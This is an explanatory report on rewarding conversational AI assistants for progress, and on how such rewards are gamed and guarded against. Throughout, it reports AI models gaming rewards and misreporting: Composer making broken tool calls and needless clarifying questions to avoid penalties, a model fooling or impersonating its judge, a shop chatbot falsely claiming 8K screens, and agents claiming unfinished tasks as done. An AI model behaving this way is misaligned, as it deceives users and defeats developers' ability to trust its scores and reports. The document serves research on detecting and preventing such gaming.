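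Dou trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 questions that require facts from several documents, and tested it on another 1,000. The score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 1:

| | Score | Answers in an invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| Rewarded for the final answer only, best version | 0.430 | 21.1% |
| Rewarded for the final answer only, end of training | 0.000 | 100% |
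| With the information reward, end of training | 0.518 | 12.3% |

When training rewarded only the final answer, the model began to produce gibberish and never recovered. Every answer in an invalid format received the same penalty of −2, so once all attempts were invalid, their scores no longer distinguished better attempts from worse ones. The information reward prevented this by giving the attempts different scores for their intermediate steps.

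However, the trained model seems to have scored higher than the untrained one because more of its answers were validly formatted. Invalid answers score zero, so dividing each model's score by its share of valid answers gives the average score for valid answers. That average was 0.62 before training (0.252 ÷ 0.409) and 0.59 after it (0.518 ÷ 0.877). The untrained model may have produced valid answers mostly to easier questions, but these figures give no sign that the trained model used evidence better.

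Dou ran each version only once, and comparing just two attempts at a time makes identical scores much more likely than comparing larger groups. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the information reward from that of the other changes to training. In one failure, the trained model read the same document twice and still gave the wrong answer.

A question can be good even when its answer reveals little. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards each question for its expected information gain, calculated before anyone answers it. If one of eight hospital offices handles disputes, asking whether it is among a particular four always gains 1 bit. Asking about a single office gains 3 bits if the answer is yes, but only 0.54 on average. Over many attempts, rewarding the actual gain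 would also favour the better question, but it would sometimes reward a lucky guess.

One study trained models on the game 20 Questions, rewarding each question according to an estimate of how much it narrowed down the possible answers. Models also earned a reward for naming the hidden object and a penalty for each question that didn't. The success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled, while a 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The estimate is based on the possible answers that the model in training generates, so a model that overlooks the right answer can earn a high reward for a question that distinguishes only between wrong ones.

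### Which conversations the methods can cover

Each method needs something that a company often lacks in real conversations:

| Method | What the developer must know | Source of the user's replies | Use of a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | a reference answer or document | simulated user, during training | rates interactivity |
| *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* | the user's complete request | simulated user, before training | decides when the assistant knows enough |
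| InfoPO | how to score the outcome | simulated user, during training | none for the information reward |
| CIGPO | the correct answer | no user, only documents | none, but a frozen model estimates probabilities |

InfoPO has the fewest requirements, because its information reward can be calculated for any conversation in which the user replies and the assistant then acts. A company could use this reward to look for wasted questions in real logs. To train on it safely, the company would also need a measure of the outcome, since training on the information reward alone left one model slightly worse than it was before training.

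None of these methods could use Ana's real conversation as it stands, because the company doesn't know the right deadline or whether the hospital accepted her letter. The company could instead write practice cases, each with an invented bill, a simulated patient and a list of what the letter must contain. An assistant might learn from these to ask for the account number and to stop asking for a bill it already has. But it would be rewarded for writing a complete letter, and a billing office might still reject a complete letter.

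Practice cases are less suitable when the goal changes during the conversation. The person who works out what kind of essay they want by rejecting drafts starts with no complete request for a developer to hide. Carla set out to dispute a charge and left with an application to cancel her whole bill, so her conversation would count as a failure if the reference answer were a dispute letter. For someone who wants company, there may be no correct answer to make more likely, and a high interactivity rating could reward the chatbot just for keeping them talking.

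The methods also give little direct credit for what the user learns. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* and InfoPO reward the assistant for finding things out, CIGPO rewards it for reading useful documents, and CollabLLM rewards the finished product. A student might get a correct solution from an assistant trained in any of these ways and still be unable to solve the next problem. To reward learning, a developer would have to include in the outcome measure a test that the student takes without the assistant, and a simulated student's score would be weak evidence of how a real student would do.

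## How progress rewards are gamed and what can limit it

Training on real users avoids some of the weaknesses of training on simulated ones. Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent that reads and changes a programmer's files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, the model behind this agent, on programmers' reactions to its work.

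Cursor collects billions of tokens from ordinary use, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests that the new version is no worse before releasing it. Each round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%.

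### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad score. One involved tool calls, the requests it makes to do its work, such as reading a file. Cursor originally left broken tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward encouraged questions even when it was time to edit.

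Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1 point, an edit that the user rejects loses 1, and a question earns nothing. On a hard request, users would keep 30% of Composer's edits, or 45% if it asked a question first:

| What Composer does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Edits at once | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| Makes a broken call that training ignores | 0 |
| Asks a question, then edits | 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 |
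| Asks questions and never edits | 0 |

The first question is useful because it makes a good edit more likely. But Composer scores highest by never making the edit. If Cursor took off half a point whenever Composer abandoned a request without an edit, asking once and then editing would score highest.

Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and the rate was falling steeply. Cursor changed the reward function and the rate stabilised, but it hasn't published the details.

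Avoiding hard edits can also make a model look better. Suppose users keep 72 of 80 easy edits and 8 of 20 hard ones, which is 80% overall. If the model stops attempting the hard ones, the share of edits kept rises to 90%, but users lose eight edits they would have kept. The 2.28% gain is therefore hard to interpret without the editing rate, which is not among the A/B results.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas programmers with work to finish will object. This is plausible for code, since people usually respond to an edit within an hour. Users' objections would be a weaker check in Ben's case, since he gave his assistant a thumbs-up. And by Cursor's own account, it was the company's monitoring that caught the excess questions.

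Developers can also catch gaming in simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports reward hacking in artificial tasks. Cursor has a product to sell, so its reports of failures are easier to believe than its reports of gains. It also published the gains without baseline rates, user numbers or margins of error.

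### When to penalise stalling

A company could take away points when its model stalls. Panagopoulos and colleagues tested this with their Stalling Index, which rises when a system keeps asking about one subject but gets little information. They trained a simulated interviewer to cover eight subjects about a missing hiker within 25 turns. It earned 10 points for covering all eight and lost a small amount for each turn.

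One version received the index as an input and lost points in proportion to it. A second received the index but lost nothing, and a third had neither. In one condition, stalling only wasted turns. In the other, the interview ended as soon as the index reached 0.10, as if the witness had lost patience. The table shows the average number of subjects covered at the end of training, over 25 runs per condition:

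| Interviewer | Stalling wastes turns | Stalling ends the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the index and a penalty | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Receives the index only | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Receives neither | 1.9 | 3.2 |

When stalling only wasted turns, the penalty did more harm than good. Stalling ended up equally rare with or without it. The interviewer without the penalty covered all eight subjects in every run, while the one with it covered 1.4 fewer on average and varied widely between runs. Panagopoulos and colleagues think the penalty made the interviewer too cautious to explore.

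The penalty was essential when stalling ended the interview. This is probably because, without the penalty, the interviewer lost only the chance of 10 points it had never yet earned, and even avoided the deductions for further turns. The penalty gave it immediate feedback on which questions to avoid.

This was easy in the experiment because the penalty used the same index that determined when the witness gave up. Real people lose patience at different points and for different reasons. The witness's answers were also scripted. Still, the results suggest that a company should set the penalty based on how much stalling harms the user. It would be high for someone about to miss a deadline and close to zero for a student practising verbs.

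### Convincing the judge

If a language model supplies the reward, an assistant can get a higher reward by becoming more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct, measured with an answer key not used in judging or training, stayed at about 20%.

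The share of answers that pass is

pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted.

Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 90% of wrong ones. An assistant that is right 20% of the time would get a pass rate of 92%, which is 72 points too high. If it were right 90% of the time, its pass rate would be 99%, only 9 points too high. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without written reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy after training was about 9 points. So the risk is greatest on tasks where the assistant is often wrong.

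Adding more judges helped only a little. Zhou had three models from different families check the answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. They still accepted 581 wrong answers, or 55% of them, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging worked much better. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1.2%, and it also prevented the problem when Zhou used it during training. But the judge has to be able to work out the answer itself, so this wouldn't help with Ana's deadline.

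*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained against a judge learned to use authoritative language and even to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Its reward rose as its accuracy fell. A different remedy, adding an opponent that argued against the model's answers, kept the judge reliable for longer.

Conversational models can learn habits much like those of Ben's assistant. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small judge asked unnecessary questions, kept reaffirming details and repeated recent turns word for word. The researchers added a reward based on length, which led to other ways of gaming the reward.

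### Simulated users, easier goals and early endings

Simulated users are another weak point because they are easier to please than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that more capable models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters for training. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a model simply told to play a user earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages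 58% of the time.

The first assistant had learned to suit the role-playing model it trained with, and making that model larger didn't help. The assistant's scores dropped sharply when Suh and colleagues paired it with the simulator based on real messages. A company could run this cheap check before testing an assistant with people.

A reward for meeting users' final goals could also teach an assistant to steer users towards easier goals. If it had a 20% chance of getting Ben's charge removed and a 95% chance of writing a letter he likes, it could expect more reward by persuading him that a letter is enough. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a gradual shift of this kind "preference laundering", though it offers only an argument, not an experiment.

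The evidence here is indirect, because there seems to be no published experiment in which a reward for meeting goals taught a model to lower those goals. The closest is the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval, which learned to talk people out of their trips. *CogManip* (2026) instructed models to steer users towards an option, keep the dialogue going or increase dependence, and found that they tended to use emotional control strategies, but it tested the effect of instructions rather than rewards.

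Scoring the assistant on the user's first goal would remove this incentive, but would also penalise the assistant that helped Carla cancel her whole bill. A judge could instead check who suggested the change and whether it left the user better off.

An assistant can also look efficient by ending a conversation too soon. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) points out that a model rewarded only for correct answers has an incentive to attempt a full answer at every turn, even when it lacks the facts. Its training method therefore also gives the model 1 point for declining to answer when a problem can't yet be solved.

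An assistant may also claim to have finished when it hasn't. *Duopra* (2026), which trains a voice agent that can listen while it speaks, deducts 0.8 points when the agent claims to have fully completed a task it has only partly done. A rule like this needs a reliable record of what the agent did, which is easier to get for tool calls than for advice.

### Ratings after the outcome is known

Users can believe that an assistant has helped them when it hasn't. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but customers had to ask about them. When training rewarded customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose but their purchases got worse. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that televisions had an 8K screen when none did.

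The researchers' solution was to collect the rating after the customer had seen the outcome. Because real purchases take time, they simulated them:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have an 8K screen.
3. The simulated customer sees this outcome and then rates the chatbot.
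4. Training favours the replies with better ratings.

The chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome, so exaggeration no longer pays.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, half to use a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half to use one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and buyers could then return the product. The usefulness score was 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for buying a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product.

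| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between a chatbot that misled people and one that helped them. For the misleading chatbot, those ratings did not correlate significantly with usefulness.

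This is among the strongest evidence for any safeguard against gaming, because it includes real people and an objective measure of the result. But the purchases were not real, and the shop had a complete list of each product's features. To do the same for Ana, a simulation would have to predict how a hospital's billing office would treat her letter. In the study, people who bought nothing also received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good product would not have lost points in hindsight, and Composer was not penalized for its questions for much the same reason.

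### Rewarding the result and charging for turns

A reward that depends only on the final outcome gives an assistant fewer intermediate scores to exploit. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives an agent 1 point if it completes the user's task correctly and 0 otherwise, and argues that this stops the agent from earning points just for correctly formatted tool calls.

The disadvantage is that many attempts then get the same score. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from problems with their tools, 38% of training tasks would have given no signal without partial credit. Its reward combines the two. An agent that completes a task gets

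reward = max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × steps beyond the first 12),

while one that doesn't gets 0.3 times the share of required actions it carried out. Finishing in 12 steps earns 1 point, finishing in 22 earns 0.8, and even a very slow success earns at least 0.3. The agent therefore gains nothing by giving up early to save steps. A separate rule halves the reward or removes it when the agent repeats itself, and four identical tool calls reduce it to zero.

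A plain penalty per turn lacks this protection. Suppose Ana's assistant could write a letter in turn 3 with a 50% chance of success, or spend all 12 turns and have a 90% chance. With a penalty of 0.05 per turn, the expected reward is 0.35 for the quick letter and 0.30 for the careful one. With a penalty of 0.02, the careful letter has the higher expected reward, at 0.66 compared with 0.44.

Cursor uses a charge that rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

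cost = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of turns, tool calls and tokens, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the twenty-fifth adds only 0.20. Extra work is therefore penalized more on a simple task than on one that already needs a lot of work. Cursor reports that such penalties taught Composer to work more efficiently, for example by making several tool calls at once. The company chose them to improve speed and cost, and did not test whether they prevent gaming.

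Scores for intermediate steps sometimes work better than outcome rewards. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter coding model trained on predictions from unfinished attempts scored 51.6%, against 49.7% when trained on completed ones, and used 52.7% fewer tokens. The predictions took account of signs such as whether the model had reproduced a fault before trying to fix it. Programming has many reliable signs of this kind, more than a conversation about a hospital bill does.

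### Using several measures at once

Combining measures helps if the trick that raises one lowers another. A reward for kept edits alone can teach Composer to avoid hard requests, but also measuring how many requests it completes would expose this. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an agent trained on productivity, proactivity and personalisation together, which learned to ask clarifying questions only when necessary. Zhou's three judges are an example of measures that share a weakness.

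Developers can also add measures as new tricks appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot using a reward model that predicted which replies psychologists would prefer. The reward kept rising, but quality on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and the chatbot often asked several questions at once.

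Two obvious fixes failed. Training on whole conversations with a simulated patient produced the same decline. Using a new reward model, trained on about 15,000 extra examples showing which habits to avoid, also produced it because the chatbot found other habits to exploit.

Updating the penalties throughout training helped. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent replies to look for habits that the reward seemed to encourage, and could write a new penalty. A judge then took off half a point for each penalised habit in a reply. Quality ended at 3.80 with this method. The language model that wrote the penalties also scored the benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but a different judge still put it ahead, by 4.06 to 3.54.

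The method only catches habits that recur in the text. It could learn to penalise stacked questions, but it would probably miss a false deadline that looks like any other fact, or special treatment for a small group of users who rarely appear among 32 replies.

### Keeping a measure out of training

Baldo and colleagues could see the decline in quality because the benchmark was not part of the reward, just as Zhou used a hidden answer key to find that the pass rate was inflated. A company could detect stalling or flattery the same way, by keeping one detector out of training and using it only to test the finished assistant.

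The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why this can work. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce a good assistant, and a test passes 90% of good assistants and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 methods, 9 good assistants and 9 bad ones pass, so a passing assistant has a 50% chance of being good. But if the company trains on the test, and bad assistants can easily learn to pass it, nearly all the bad ones will pass. The chance that a passing assistant is good then falls back to about 10%.

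One objection is that a company still optimises a measure it withholds from training if it uses that measure to decide what to release. If it tries ten methods that all produce bad assistants, and each assistant has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Engineers also learn from failed tests and adjust the next version, much as release tests can slowly select for flattery. The essay accepts that developers can overfit to a withheld test, but argues that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on it directly.

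Even a little tuning can make a measure look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned an LLM judge until it agreed with people on 80% of cases in a set of 15 software projects, but agreement on the full set of 54 was 51.9%.

A reply to the essay, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful for training and others as withheld tests. It would make sense to train an assistant to use information the user has already given, since a judge can check this fairly easily. Flattery is better suited to a withheld test, because a model trained on a flattery detector might learn subtler ways to flatter. A company could also keep a second test that plays no part in release decisions, and replace the first test when the two begin to give different results.

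### Following up with a random sample of users

The remaining safeguard is to find out what happened to some of the users. A company could choose 1,000 people at random, with their consent, and check six weeks later whether they got what they wanted. If the assistant can't tell who is in the sample, it can't treat those people differently.

If about half of them succeeded, the estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, as long as nearly everyone could be traced. The company couldn't use so imprecise an estimate to choose between versions released every five hours, but it could detect a 10-point fall in success while ratings rose. If the assistant misled 2% of users, the sample would include only about 20 of them, so the company would need to sample more heavily from people it thought were at risk.

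No published study seems to have tested this method as a check on an assistant trained to make progress. Cursor plans a step in this direction. Jackson and colleagues expect that as Composer takes on longer tasks, feedback will arrive less often but cover a complete result instead of a single edit.

If the company used the follow-up as a reward, collecting the results by survey would give the assistant a reason to leave people with a good impression. Hospital records would be safer, because even if the assistant convinced Ben that the $310 was gone, the balance on his account wouldn't change.
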